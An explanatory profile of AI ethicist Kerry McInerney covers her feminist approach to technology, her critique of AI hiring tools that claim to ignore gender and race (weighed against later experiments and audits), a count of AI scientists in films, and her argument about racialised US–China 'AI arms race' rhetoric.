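# Kerry McInerney on gender, race and the framing of AI hype and risk

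## Kerry McInerney's career, books and feminist approach to technology

Kerry McInerney is an AI ethicist who studies how gender and race shape artificial intelligence and the stories people tell about it. She lectures in computer science at the University of Auckland and was previously a researcher at the University of Cambridge for several years. She works in feminist AI ethics, the study of how power, including power tied to gender and race, shapes who builds AI, who benefits from it and whom it harms. Her main arguments concern hiring software that supposedly ignores gender and race, the portrayal of AI scientists in film, talk of an "AI arms race" between the United States and China, and people's hopes and fears about advanced AI. She did much of this work with others, most often Eleanor Drage, a Cambridge colleague with whom she hosted a podcast and wrote or edited three books.

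McInerney came to computing from the social sciences. According to the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' profile *Dr Kerry McInerney (née Mackereth)*, she took a first degree in human, social and political sciences at Cambridge, then a master's and a doctorate in gender studies. After a postdoc in gender and technology at the same centre, she joined the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute for research on AI and society. There she and Haydn Belfield led a project on how AI affects international relations, according to the Leverhulme Centre's *Kerry McInerney (Nee Mackereth)*. She also held a research fellowship at the AI Now Institute, a policy think tank in New York. In the University of Auckland interview *Take 10 with... Kerry McInerney*, she said the biggest surprise of her research was ending up in a computer science department as a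 humanist and social scientist. Her newest projects there are on AI toys, particularly the risks of "cute" design for children, and on the links between AI and nuclear technology.

McInerney used to publish as Kerry Mackereth, so earlier papers, including the hiring study with Drage, appear under that name. The 2023 collection *Feminist AI* uses both surnames, listing McInerney as an editor and Mackereth as a chapter author.

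In the Auckland interview, McInerney described a big part of the research as trying to "puncture both the positive and negative hype that surrounds AI". AI hype means exaggerated claims about what AI does or will do, and McInerney applies the term to fears as well as promises. These fears mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. McInerney calls people who warn of this "AI doomers" and contrasts them with Silicon Valley's optimists. Calling a warning hype implies that it is exaggerated, which many AI safety researchers would dispute. McInerney says she wants people to feel able to use AI or refuse it, without feeling that somebody else has already chosen for them.

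### Three questions about good technology

McInerney and Drage started their podcast, The Good Robot, in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. They asked their guests the same three questions: what good technology is, whether it can exist at all, and what feminism can do to bring it closer. The podcast's own page still opens with these questions. The show had passed 55,000 downloads by February 2024, according to Gates Cambridge's *Why technology needs feminism* (2024). McInerney has probably stepped back since then. *Dr Kerry McInerney*, a profile by the speakers' bureau Celebrity Speakers, lists her as co-host from 2021 to 2025, and the description of a June 2026 episode, *Community technology is the future with Dave Griffiths*, names only Drage as host.

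Some guests come close to answering "no" to the second question. The hosts' own answer centres on the word "complicit". In a Good Robot episode about their essay collection, Drage concluded that "there is no perfect technology", using the example of a blood glucose monitor. The device is about as clearly good as technology gets for a person with type 1 diabetes, since it keeps them alive. But a colleague of theirs who has diabetes points out that the companies behind such devices also make products that she strongly opposes because she thinks they push people to count calories and promote eating disorders. She depends on the monitor, which ties her to a business whose other work she thinks does harm.

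McInerney's own example was knitting needles, which are cheap and simple and clearly bring her joy. But hand knitting takes a lot of time, wool is expensive, and people who avoid animal products may not want to wear it. She suspects that the alternative, synthetic fibre, is worse for the environment.

One objection is that if knitting needles are complicit, then everything is, and the word no longer distinguishes a hobby from a surveillance system. Drage and McInerney did not rank complicities in that conversation or say how much is too much. The idea is still useful because it separates two judgements that people tend to confuse, one about what a device does for its user and one about the company and supply chain behind it. The colleague with diabetes can keep wearing the monitor and still object to its manufacturer.

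It also leaves room for people who would rather stop using a technology. In the essay collection, the scholar Jack Halberstam argues for quitting social media altogether. McInerney admires the provocation but has not quit. She described herself as "very complicit in social media use" and finds it "really complicated" that something that may well be bad for society also brings her a lot of joy. Her position is less clear-cut than Halberstam's, but it is probably closer to how most people live with technology they have doubts about.

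### Gender and race as structures of power

In an early Good Robot episode, Drage explained what the hosts meant by feminism. She called it a common-sense response to the fact that people are still killed, violated and discriminated against because of imbalances of power, and added that feminism "always asks questions about power". Most of McInerney's work is based on this broad definition, which is not limited to women.

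The more familiar way to think about gender and race treats them as attributes of individuals, like age or postcode. On this view, a system is unfair when it gives different treatment to two people who differ only in gender or race, and the remedy is to make the system ignore the attribute or to even out its results. Engineers like this view for good reason, since it gives them something to measure.

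In McInerney's view, gender and race are also structures, long-standing arrangements that steer work, money, trust and danger towards some groups and away from others. These structures can enter an AI system even if its database has no column for gender or race, through the records a company happens to keep, the jobs it chooses to automate, or the small group of people who decide what the product is for. On this account, race is partly something societies do. Scholars use the term racialisation for the social process by which people, countries or things acquire racial meaning.

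Voice assistants show the difference between treating gender as an attribute of users and treating it as a structure. Siri and Alexa take orders, and for years the public knew both as women's voices. If gender is an attribute of users, one question is whether the assistant understands women as accurately as men, which a tester could quickly check by counting errors on a set of recordings. Seeing gender as a structure means asking why a machine built to obey sounds like a woman, who decided that, and whose work it imitates. Those questions would remain even if error rates were identical for every group. More varied training data would help with the errors, but it wouldn't change the choice of a woman's voice.

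McInerney and Drage's book *Reprogram* takes up this example. The book's description on the website of Backstory, a London bookshop, lists "subservient, feminized assistants like Siri and Alexa" among the ways the industry fails women. In a chapter of *Feminist AI* that runs from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, to Alexa, the scholar Jennifer Rhee connects digital assistants to care work, which households and employers have mostly left to women.

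The structural question is useful because it reveals something that an error count misses. I don't need to be a feminist to find it odd that the default servant is female.

It is also much harder to settle. The design clearly echoes an old stereotype, but the claim that it makes people treat women worse is about behaviour and needs its own evidence. A manufacturer might reply that customers prefer a woman's voice. McInerney's side can answer that this preference is itself part of the structure. That may be true, but if every preference counts as proof, nothing could count against the theory. The structural view is most useful when it leads to a claim that somebody can check.

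Error counts also have a weakness. In their chapter of *Feminist AI*, Judy Wajcman and Erin Young doubt that an "objective" measure of fairness exists at all, according to Ericka Johnson's (2025) review of the book. Somebody has to decide which groups to compare and which errors matter before measuring anything.

### The books and their reception

*Feminist AI: Critical Perspectives on Algorithms, Data, and Intelligent Machines* (2023) is an academic collection from Oxford University Press that McInerney edited with Drage, Jude Browne and Stephen Cave. It grew out of a two-year Cambridge project on gender and technology that, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, brought academics and industry together to share knowledge about AI ethics and diversity. The contributors include philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists, activists and artists, and their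 positions differ.

McInerney's own chapter, published under the name Mackereth, is about gender-based violence and predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Its subtitle is "A Feminist Abolitionist Approach". Abolitionists, in this sense, want to replace police and prisons with other ways of keeping people safe, so more accurate forecasts would not answer their objection to predictive policing. McInerney also co-wrote a chapter on the cultural image of the AI engineer with Cave, Drage and Kanta Dihal.

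Johnson, who reviewed the collection for the science studies journal *Tecnoscienza*, called it "a true tour de force". She liked the range of voices and methods, and thought a shared attention to power unified them. She also praised the editors for resisting the habit of treating AI as brand new. Several chapters apply lessons that feminist scholars of technology worked out decades ago. Her main complaint was that only three chapters were free to read when the book came out, which shut out students and poorer institutions, though the publisher appeared to have made the rest free by the time she wrote.

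In another review of *Feminist AI*, Kimberlyn Harrison sorted the chapters into histories, critiques of present systems, and attempts to imagine alternatives. She put McInerney's policing chapter among the critiques that draw on "racial capitalism", the idea that economies profit by exploiting racialised groups. Harrison found no fault with the book and compared its potential reach and accessibility with those of two well-known works, Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* and Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*. McInerney is less sure that the book is accessible, and on the podcast she fondly said of it, "she's dense".

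Both reviewers were persuaded by the book's approach, and neither challenges its central idea much or disputes a particular chapter's argument. Johnson hopes that the word "feminist" in the title won't scare off colleagues who ought to read the book, and Harrison calls feminist theory "invaluable" to the study of technology. The reviews offer praise but little argument that would change the mind of an engineer who thinks bias is a measurement problem.

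*The Good Robot: Why Technology Needs Feminism*, which Bloomsbury published on 22 February 2024, was partly a response to that density. McInerney and Drage edited the book, but other people wrote most of it, nearly all of them early guests on the podcast. Each contributor wrote about 2,000 words under a title beginning "Good technology is...", and one essay argues that good technology "challenges power". Drage said she had gone through the text replacing words such as "ontology" with phrases like "forms of being".

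The essays vary widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who was working at Google, argues against the idea of intelligence as a contest for survival. The filmmaker Frances Negrón-Muntaner writes about an art project in Puerto Rico in which she took over a cash machine and used it to ask people what they valued. This essay has stayed with McInerney most. She likes the idea of remaking an ugly symbol of capitalism or colonialism into something else. The editors chose the contributors and the prompt, but the contributors wrote the answers, so attributing the book's arguments to McInerney and Drage would nearly always be a mistake.

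McInerney and Drage wrote *Reprogram* together for Princeton University Press. The Leverhulme Centre's page dates it to 2026 and gives the subtitle *Why Big Tech Is Broken and How Feminism Can Fix It*. A Finnish bookseller lists it as in stock under the one-word title. The publisher's description, which is more hopeful than the subtitle, presents the book as a set of portraits of people already trying to change the industry, including computer scientists who program "beyond the gender binary" and union workers who stand up to large technology companies. According to the description, McInerney and Drage argue that changing AI is possible as well as necessary. McInerney similarly told the University of Auckland that Big Tech's approach to AI is "quite broken" but doesn't have to be this way, and that many of the good uses of AI may not be the profitable ones.

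## The case against hiring software that claims to ignore gender and race

McInerney's most detailed case against a commercial AI claim concerns software that scores job candidates' recorded interview answers. Some vendors sell this software as a form of debiasing, an attempt to make decisions fairer by removing the influence of traits such as gender and race. In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) dispute two of the vendors' claims. The first is that the software assesses people objectively because gender and race have been removed from the system. The second is that removing them makes hiring fairer, helps a company reach its diversity goals and prepares the way for a true meritocracy.

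Drage and Mackereth drew their evidence from marketing material. They searched the websites of three vendors, Retorio (599 pages), HireVue (579 pages) and myInterview (97 pages), along with nine white papers, for the words "bias", "diversity", "race" and "gender", and closely read the passages they found. Retorio and myInterview analysed video. HireVue had stopped doing so after an external audit and analysed candidates' words instead. All three related their analysis to the "Big Five" personality traits (extroversion, agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism).

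Drage and Mackereth did not test any software, because the algorithms are mostly trade secrets, and they say that discriminatory outcomes are not their subject. They also chose the three vendors partly because journalists had already embarrassed them. So the paper can show that a sales claim is confused or unsupported, but not that a product turns away more women. The three vendors were probably not unusual, though. Drage and Mackereth checked a trade magazine's list of ten video interviewing tools and found five whose makers claimed to reduce bias but offered no evidence.

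"Does AI Debias Recruitment?" gives four reasons why vendors' claims that their hiring software ignores gender and race are misleading. First, vendors treat gender and race as details that can be removed from a candidate's file, when they are also systems of power. Second, handing "diversity work" to software lets a company avoid changing its own culture. Third, the software's view of a candidate is not neutral, because judging character from faces and manner has a long racist history. Fourth, the software helps to create the "ideal candidate" it is supposed to find.

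### Why deleting gender does not remove it

Retorio described its models as "blind to age, gender, or skin color". Censia, another recruitment company, sold an "anonymous mode" that recruiters could switch on to hide names, email addresses and gender. Drage and Mackereth object that gender and race have already shaped the rest of the application, including how people talk about themselves and which behaviour an interviewer reads as confident or warm.

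Engineers call a narrower version of this problem proxy discrimination, in which a permitted trait stands in for a forbidden one. The famous case is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) recounts that Amazon trained the tool on ten years of its own résumés, and that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

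An example with invented numbers shows how software can favor men without data on gender. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and are equally good at it. Sixty of the men and 20 of the women mention having captained a sports team. Most of the company's past hires were men, many of them captains, so software trained on those hires, with no gender column, gives captains 60 points and everybody else 50. The company interviews the 80 captains, so the shortlist is 75% male.

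The vendor might then notice that men average 56 points and women 52, and add four points to every woman's score. The averages now match. But the female captains now have 64 points, the male captains 60, the other women 54 and the other men 50, so the top 80 are the same people as before.

Retorio said it would go further and adjust both the averages and the distributions in its training and test data if it found significant differences between groups. Matching whole distributions could fix the invented shortlist, but a vendor can only do it by knowing who is a man and who is a woman. The method may be sensible, but it relies on gender instead of ignoring it. Drage and Mackereth quote the passage as an example of stripping out gender and race, which blurs the difference between removing that information and using it to adjust the data.

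Deleting every proxy isn't a good solution either. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, point out that places, word choice and education can signal identity, and that these details are often inseparable from achievements an employer should care about. Captaining a team, for example, may be evidence of leadership, but it's hard to decide how much weight it deserves, and Drage and Mackereth's argument doesn't include a rule for doing so.

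### How software helps to make the ideal candidate

The fourth reason, the most original part of the paper, is that the software can reinforce the idea of a good employee that it was built on. An employer tells the vendor which traits its good employees have, or the vendor trains a model on people who did well in the past. The software then scores applicants by how closely they match. Applicants find out what scores well and rehearse it, and some universities have begun to offer practice for AI interviews. The company hires the people who are best at displaying those traits, and their records can then be used as evidence of what makes a good employee. Mackereth called this "a feedback loop" in remarks to The Register that TechInformed reprinted.

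Some vendors talk about "culture fit". Retorio said its software could estimate how likely a person was to thrive in an organisation's culture. If that culture is mostly white and male, fitting in may partly mean sounding like the people already there. A company that bought the tool to increase diversity could therefore end up with a less diverse workforce.

Drage and Mackereth also make a stronger claim, that the software helps to create the traits it measures. They draw on the feminist physicist Karen Barad, who uses quantum experiments to argue that an observer can't be cleanly separated from what is observed. Quantum experiments are very different from job interviews, and a psychologist could reply that some people were conscientious before any software assessed them. But the feedback loop could arise without the physics if employers reward a performance and applicants learn it, and a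 researcher could check whether both happen.

The paper's scepticism about face-reading has the most direct support. Drage and Mackereth trace the practice to Katherine Blackford, who promoted hiring by facial analysis in the early twentieth century. They also cite a 2021 test of Retorio's software by journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting. Glasses lowered an actor's score for conscientiousness, and a headscarf lowered the score for neuroticism. Adding a bookshelf or art to the background made the software rate another test subject as much more conscientious. The test showed that the scores depended on things with no obvious link to personality, though Drage and Mackereth acknowledge that it didn't prove racial bias.

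Cambridge computer science undergraduates worked with the two researchers on the Personality Machine, a public demonstration of the same weakness. The University of Cambridge's project page, *Personality Machine by Group Lima*, compares the vendors' promise to a lie detector that sees through the face to "the real you". The tool gives Big Five personality scores for a person's image, and users can watch the scores change. A different expression, outfit, lighting or background can produce radically different scores, according to AIhub's *Studying AI recruitment tools* (2022). Euan Ong, one of the students, said that such models often pick up "spurious correlations" between personality and unrelated properties of an image, such as its brightness.

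If the people rated as outgoing in the training pictures sat in brighter rooms, for instance, a model could score brightness and label the result extroversion. A candidate could then raise their extroversion score by using a brighter lamp.

Ong called the tool a "toy version" of the models the students believed companies used. It illustrates a mechanism but does not measure commercial products. A vendor might correct for lighting, and only a test of the vendor's own software would show whether it does. The broadcaster's trial is therefore better evidence, even though it was small.

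Drage and Mackereth end with three recommendations. Developers, who now tend to correct single instances of bias, should look at the inequalities that shape recruitment as a whole. HR departments should learn the limits of what they buy and make vendors disclose where they use AI and how it evaluates people. AI ethicists, regulators and policymakers should scrutinise the vendors' claims and how employers use the products. On this last point, they endorse a proposal that candidates should know when software is assessing them and be able to ask for another method. The advice to HR departments is the easiest to act on, since a buyer can put it in a contract. The advice to developers is much vaguer, and an engineer could agree with it and still not know what to change.

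### Human recruiters as the alternative

The vendors' best reply is that the alternative is human recruiters, who choose badly. Webster cites a well-known experiment in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with African American-sounding names. A company can't easily retrain thousands of managers, but it can inspect one piece of software, correct it and apply the same standard to every applicant. On this view, software only has to be less biased than the recruiter it replaces. Drage and Mackereth never make that comparison, though they accept that AI tools may help companies to hire more diverse workforces.

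Economists Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) have since compared AI and human evaluation in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* They advertised a real web developer job in the United States and invited 726 applicants to type answers to five interview questions. They told a randomly chosen group that AI would evaluate their answers and the rest that a hiring team would. Telling applicants that AI would evaluate them raised the share of women who finished from about 52% to 69% and lowered the share of men who finished from 60% to 48%. A separate survey suggested that women in tech expected less bias from the software than from people.

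The economists then asked 507 people who worked in tech, most of them with hiring experience, to rate a sample of these applications out of 100. When the raters saw first names, men averaged 74.5 and women 71.6. When they also saw the AI's score, the gap shrank to about one point, too small to distinguish from chance. The AI had scored men and women about equally.

Among a third group of raters, who saw no names and no AI scores, the gap almost disappeared, falling to 0.2 points. This supports the vendors' basic intuition that hiding gender works, at least for people reading typed answers, but an employer can hide names without buying any AI.

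Avery and colleagues also estimated how biased the software would have to be before it did harm. In their simulation, a bias of 25% against women left fewer women at the very top of the ranking than there would have been without AI, but smaller biases did not. The estimate assumes that raters would trust the scores as much as before, which they might not if the scores plainly favoured men.

The same three economists and Edwin Ip followed this with a larger experiment, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026). They drew 3,296 applicants for three kinds of tech job and used an interview platform whose clients included over 60% of Fortune 100 companies. The platform's commercial AI and professional recruiters independently scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The AI worked only from transcripts, without faces, voices or CVs.

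Men made up 59% of the people interviewed. They were 63% of the recruiters' top quarter but only 48% of the AI's. Candidates from underrepresented racial minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic, made up 30% of the recruiters' top quarter and 37% of the AI's. (The AI's top tenth was even more diverse, but the recruiters gave so many identical scores that their top tenth and top quarter were the same list, so the top quarter is the fairer comparison.)

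The AI's scores also predicted candidates' later job moves better than the recruiters' scores did. The economists looked up candidates on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80% of them. A candidate whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role. The figure for the recruiters' scores was 3.9 points, and their scores added almost no predictive power once the AI's score was known. The recruiters seemed to rely heavily on a candidate's first answer, and their scores drifted over the working day.

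These are good results for the software, but the prediction is weak in absolute terms. The AI's score accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. Finding a job is also different from doing it well. Other employers decided who got those jobs, and because the platform is so widely used, some may have relied on similar software. If so, the score was partly predicting how similar software would rate the same candidates.

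The recruiters watched or listened to the interviews, but the AI read transcripts, so it isn't clear whether the AI was the better judge or whether transcripts are a fairer basis for judging. Having a group of recruiters read transcripts would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The 2026 experiment also offers some unexpected support for Drage and Mackereth, because removing gender labels did not make the results independent of gender. The AI was given no information about gender, yet it scored women about a quarter of a standard deviation above men. This was not the danger critics had in mind, and the scores alone can't show whether women gave better answers or the model gave higher scores to a style more common among women.

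The recorded format also put applicants off. When the economists asked applicants only to confirm their interest, 85% did, compared with 68% of those invited to a live online interview who took part and 40% of those asked to record one who did so. Women were about five points less likely than men to complete the recording, so an employer whose scoring system favours women could still lose many of them before scoring begins. This time, telling applicants that AI would judge them made no clear difference to either sex, so the earlier finding that AI encourages women may not hold outside typed interviews.

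### Audits of résumé screening

Audits of language models that screen résumés have produced much worse results. Wilson and Caliskan used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions, and varied only the names on the résumés, choosing ones associated with Black women, Black men, white women or white men. Three openly available models ranked the résumés by how closely their text matched each job description. The researchers checked who made the top 10% for each model in each of nine occupations, giving 27 tests.

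Men's names did better in 51.9% of the tests, women's names in 11.1%, and the rest showed no significant difference. White-associated names did better in 85.1% and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Black men fared worst. In direct comparisons with white men, the models never favoured them in a single test. (These figures count tests. They don't mean that a white applicant had an 85% chance of selection.)

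Webster ran a similar test on eight commercial chatbots, changing only the name and email address on three résumés, and found racial and gender biases that varied with the context. In a second experiment, Webster tested whether the chatbots could tell qualified candidates from unqualified ones. Some that had looked unbiased were only matching keywords. Because a screener that can't assess candidates will treat them all alike, Webster wants auditors to test for competence as well as fairness.

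The wider evidence is mixed. Webster also cites a large experiment in which several leading language models scored women higher and Black men lower, and a comparison in which a model built for hiring was fairer and more accurate than general-purpose ones. Both audits tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages probably apply to software that employers are already replacing.

Name-swap audits can also miss bias because they change only the name. They catch a model that reacts to "Mr" or "Ms" but miss one that reacts to sports captaincy. The software in the invented example would pass such an audit. So would any tool that deletes names first, which is the kind of tool whose makers claim it ignores gender and race.

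### What would settle the dispute

The evidence counts against the vendors' first claim, that software becomes objective once gender and race are removed, because gender showed up in the scores of an AI that read only transcripts. The second claim has more support. In these American tech jobs, AI assessment produced more diverse shortlists than recruiters did, although the résumé audits show that a different tool could do the reverse. These results don't support face-reading, since the AI in both field experiments worked from text. No one followed successful candidates into a company to see whether its culture had changed, so Drage and Mackereth's worry about outsourcing "diversity work" remains untested.

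A proper test would use the commercial products at several employers, including some outside tech. It would randomly assign real applicants to be assessed by recruiters working as usual, recruiters reading anonymous transcripts, AI reading the same transcripts, or AI analysing video. The employers would have to hire some people whom each method ranked low, to show how rejected candidates would have done. Researchers could then compare job performance, pay, promotion and departures by gender and race over a few years. They should also repeat the test after the software has trained on its own hires, when Drage and Mackereth's feedback loop would start to show.

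## Gender and race in stories about AI: scientists in film and the US–China arms race

McInerney has also studied films about scientists who build AI and the American account of a race with China to lead in AI. Both kinds of story reach far more people than a vendor's white paper does. She and three colleagues studied the films mainly by counting characters. Her solo study of the arms race was qualitative and examined racial meaning in news coverage and policy documents.

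### Who builds AI on screen

In *Who Makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal, Drage and McInerney looked for AI scientists in popular films released between 1920 and 2020. They started with 1,413 films that had earned a lot of money or won prizes. The titles came from lists in publications such as The Guardian, Science and Wired UK, according to Barker's summary of the study, *How do you picture AI scientists?* The researchers kept the films that featured "autonomous technology", which included the Terminator but not Frankenstein's monster.

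That left 142 films, of which 86 showed or referred to at least one AI scientist or engineer. The four found 116 of these figures, 107 of them male and nine (8%) female. The total includes non-human figures, among them nine corporations led by men, a female alien and a female emoji who runs a company in The Emoji Movie. Counting only humans changes the proportion little, with 88 men and seven women (7%). The first woman was Frau Farbissina in the 1997 comedy Austin Powers.

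The count is hard to dispute, but one comparison based on it is shaky because it sets a century of films against a recent figure for the industry. Cave and colleagues point out that women make up 22% of real AI professionals, compared with 8% of those on screen. A fairer comparison would use only films from the 2010s, the decade that supplied six of the nine women. AI films may also not be unusual in showing so few women. Cave and colleagues cite a study by the Geena Davis Institute, which researches gender in the media, that found women were 8.6% of on-screen characters in computer science.

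Women were even rarer among the directors. No woman was the sole director of any of the 142 films, and only two films, which Barker names as Jupiter Ascending and Captain Marvel, had a female co-director. The Matrix films, by the Wachowski sisters, were not counted because the four researchers recorded how directors publicly presented themselves when each film came out.

The four also looked for recurring types of character, and classed 38 of the 116 scientists as geniuses. Their main example is Tony Stark of Iron Man, who designed a circuit board at age four and later solves time travel in a night. In 32 of the 86 films a corporation made the AI, and in ten the military did. In 19 films a man built humanlike AI to satisfy a private longing, such as to replace someone he had lost, create an ideal lover or copy himself. In the University of Cambridge's *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender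 inequality in AI*, McInerney said that cinema had long used stories about AI to "perpetuate male fantasies".

Most of the few women had lower status than a man. Three worked for a man, and two more were the wife and the daughter of a male genius. The wife is Evelyn Caster in *Transcendence*, who has a doctorate like her husband. A fan asks for "Dr Caster's" autograph, meaning her husband's, though Evelyn is standing next to him. This part of the study depends more on interpretation than the headcount does. The main report lists three women who die or sacrifice themselves for the plot, while a blog post by Cave, Dihal and colleagues, also called *Who Makes AI?*, adds Evelyn Caster as a fourth.

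Thirty-seven of the 38 geniuses were male, but this mostly reflects the shortage of women among the scientists. Because 92% of all the scientists were male, about 35 of the geniuses would have been male even if screenwriters had chosen which scientists were geniuses without regard to gender. The share of AI scientists portrayed as geniuses, a third, matters more because part of the argument about women's careers depends on it.

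### Whether the films put women off

In the blog post, Cave and colleagues write that these portrayals are "likely to be discouraging women" from the profession. In the main report they say, more carefully, that showing AI scientists as geniuses "may" discourage women. The evidence for this effect comes from other people's research, since the headcount didn't measure how films influence career choices.

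The best-known example is Dana Scully, the doctor and FBI agent in the television series The X-Files. The Geena Davis Institute's *The "Scully Effect"* (2018) surveyed 2,021 American women aged 25 or over. Of those working in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), 63% said Scully had been their role model. The blog post makes the stronger claim that she was a reason they went into science. Of the women who had seen at least eight episodes, 24% had worked in STEM, compared with 16% of other women.

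The survey can't show that the programme caused the difference, because girls who already liked science may have been keener to watch it. The women also chose to take part, and 21st Century Fox, which owned the show, helped to run the study. The survey covered only whether a female scientist had encouraged women, so it can't show whether a hundred male ones put them off.

Cave and colleagues have a better argument about brilliance. They cite psychological research by Lin Bian and others, who found that women lose interest in fields that emphasise brilliance over other qualities. If films such as Iron Man teach viewers that only prodigies build AI, they could put women off the field in the same way, but somebody would need to check that viewers do learn this from them. Cave and colleagues also cite a survey in which 18% of 1,000 women named "perceptions" as the main thing that puts women off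 working in technology. Those perceptions might come from films, but they might equally come from school or friends in the industry.

*Fairy godmothers robots* reports an experiment that comes closer to a direct test. The researchers randomly assigned girls to watch television clips of girls doing stereotypical things such as discussing fashion, clips of women and girls doing things such as building a robot, or neither. Girls who saw the stereotypical clips were more interested in homemaking or fashion design and more likely to picture scientists as men. So television can change the interests girls report, at least soon afterwards. But the clips weren't about AI, and the experiment measured questionnaire answers rather than which degrees the girls went on to take.

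The films may also be a symptom of inequality in the field. A director who wanted a believable AI laboratory in 1990 would probably have filled it with men, and the journal version of *Who makes AI?* lists parallels with real-life inequality among its explanations for the missing women. Films plausibly add to that inequality, but nobody knows how much. Researchers could test this by showing teenagers one of two versions of the same AI film, with either a man or a woman as the scientist, and seeing what they go on to study.

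### From rivalry to "Yellow Techno-Peril"

Talk of an AI arms race presents AI development as a contest between states that only one can win. It spread quickly in the United States from about 2017, with China as the opponent. Other critics had already objected that it was inaccurate and encouraged unsafe development. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), McInerney adds that it revives old racial fears of China.

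McInerney had tried out the argument in an essay for the AI Now Institute on "AI nationalism", the belief that a country's place in the world depends on its AI. The essay includes a discussion of gender that the later article mostly leaves out. Following the scholar Anne Anlin Cheng, she wrote that Westerners have long imagined Asian women as ornamental and artificial, and so as close to machines.

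For the article, McInerney set up eight daily Google alerts during 2022 and 2023 for terms such as "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition". She skimmed the headlines, picked out relevant pieces, mostly from American media, and added them to a timeline of arms race rhetoric that AI Now was building. She then analysed the language closely. She treats race as a structure of power, so she wasn't trying to prove that particular officials hold racist beliefs.

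The argument starts with the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who predicted in 1993 that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilisations. Huntington wrote that the question in such conflicts is "what are you?", and governments can't bargain over the answer as they can over tariffs. McInerney finds the same view in American talk about AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official US body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, said in its 2021 final report that America must win the AI competition with China and that this was also a competition of values. Craig Smith, a journalist connected to the commission, attributed China's advantage in AI partly to Confucius and wrote of the "docility" with which Chinese citizens accept controls on their liberties. In 2023 Richard Moore, a US Air Force general, said that America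 was "a Judeo-Christian society" with a moral compass, and that not everybody had one.

Smith's and Moore's remarks fit McInerney's argument very well. The commission's report is weaker evidence, because "values" can mean elections, courts and civil liberties, which differ between places with a similar culture. Taiwan, for example, shares much of China's Confucian heritage and is a democracy. McInerney also worries that comparisons with evolution could revive the idea of races competing to survive. One of her examples is the defence analyst Paul Scharre's comparison of military AI to species that keep adapting to each other. Her objection to it seems a stretch, since Scharre was describing how competition in speed can run out of control.

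McInerney explains why Americans would fear China in particular by drawing on techno-Orientalism, a term David Morley and Kevin Robins coined in 1995 for Western portrayals of Asia as technologically advanced yet alien or threatening. They had in mind Japan, whose carmakers had alarmed Americans in the 1980s. Japan's boom ended in the early 1990s, but McInerney argues that the fear survived and shifted to China as its target. It then combined with the "Yellow Peril", a much older Western fear of invasion or domination by Asian people, to form what she calls Yellow Techno-Peril. The Japanese case is her best historical evidence because Japan was a democracy and a military ally, so the Americans who panicked about it weren't worried about an attack.

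Finally, she argues that this kind of fear treats Chinese people as extensions of the Chinese state. In Detroit in 1982, two men angry about Japanese competition and layoffs in the car industry beat Vincent Chin to death, blaming him for the lost jobs. Chin was a Chinese American draftsman who had nothing to do with Japan or its cars. McInerney discusses this killing alongside the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. MIT Technology Review found that the programme had expanded to cover almost any case with a link to China, and that 88% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. In 2021 three Republican senators proposed barring Chinese nationals from visas for graduate study in STEM, but their bill failed. McInerney cites reporting in Nature that researchers of Chinese descent remained afraid after the China Initiative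 ended.

The 88% figure is troubling but hard to interpret, because investigators looking for Chinese state espionage might expect many suspects to have ties to China. A better test of racial profiling would compare how often charges collapsed for defendants of Chinese heritage and for others. The two cases are also only loosely linked to AI, since Chin's killers were angry about foreign competition in the car industry and the China Initiative covered far more than AI. They show what happens when people confuse an ethnic group with a foreign competitor, which is a good reason to be careful, but they aren't evidence that talk of an AI arms race has caused similar harm.

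McInerney ends by recommending that journalists, politicians and researchers ask whether "arms race" is accurate or useful before they use the phrase, given that AI isn't in itself a weapon and private companies do most of the development. She says they should stop presenting the US and China as irreconcilable civilisations, and should check whether their words treat Chinese people, in China or abroad, as agents of Beijing. She also wants more research on how race shapes the international politics of AI.

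### The case that the rivalry is real

McInerney collected articles through a Google alert for "AI arms race", so her sample was bound to include people talking about an arms race. She selected articles for relevance and gives no totals, so she can show that influential people use civilisational language but not how common it is in American coverage. Several of her most striking quotations, including Smith's, date from before the alerts began.

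McInerney deliberately leaves out how AI is discussed in China. That's a reasonable limit for one article, but it means readers see only the American side. The Chinese government has its own plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. If Chinese officials also speak of a contest between civilisations, some of the American language may be a response to theirs.

A defence official could reject all the claims about Confucius and still want America to stay ahead. The two countries are nuclear-armed rivals, and an advantage in AI could help either one break into computer networks, sift intelligence or direct weapons. China is a one-party state that has violently persecuted the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and has used AI for surveillance and repression. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, advocates of racing often add that China would race whatever America did, in which case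 America would lose its lead by slowing down alone. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy site that criticises the race, quotes a warning that delay would leave future Americans to face "a 21st century adversary with 20th century tools".

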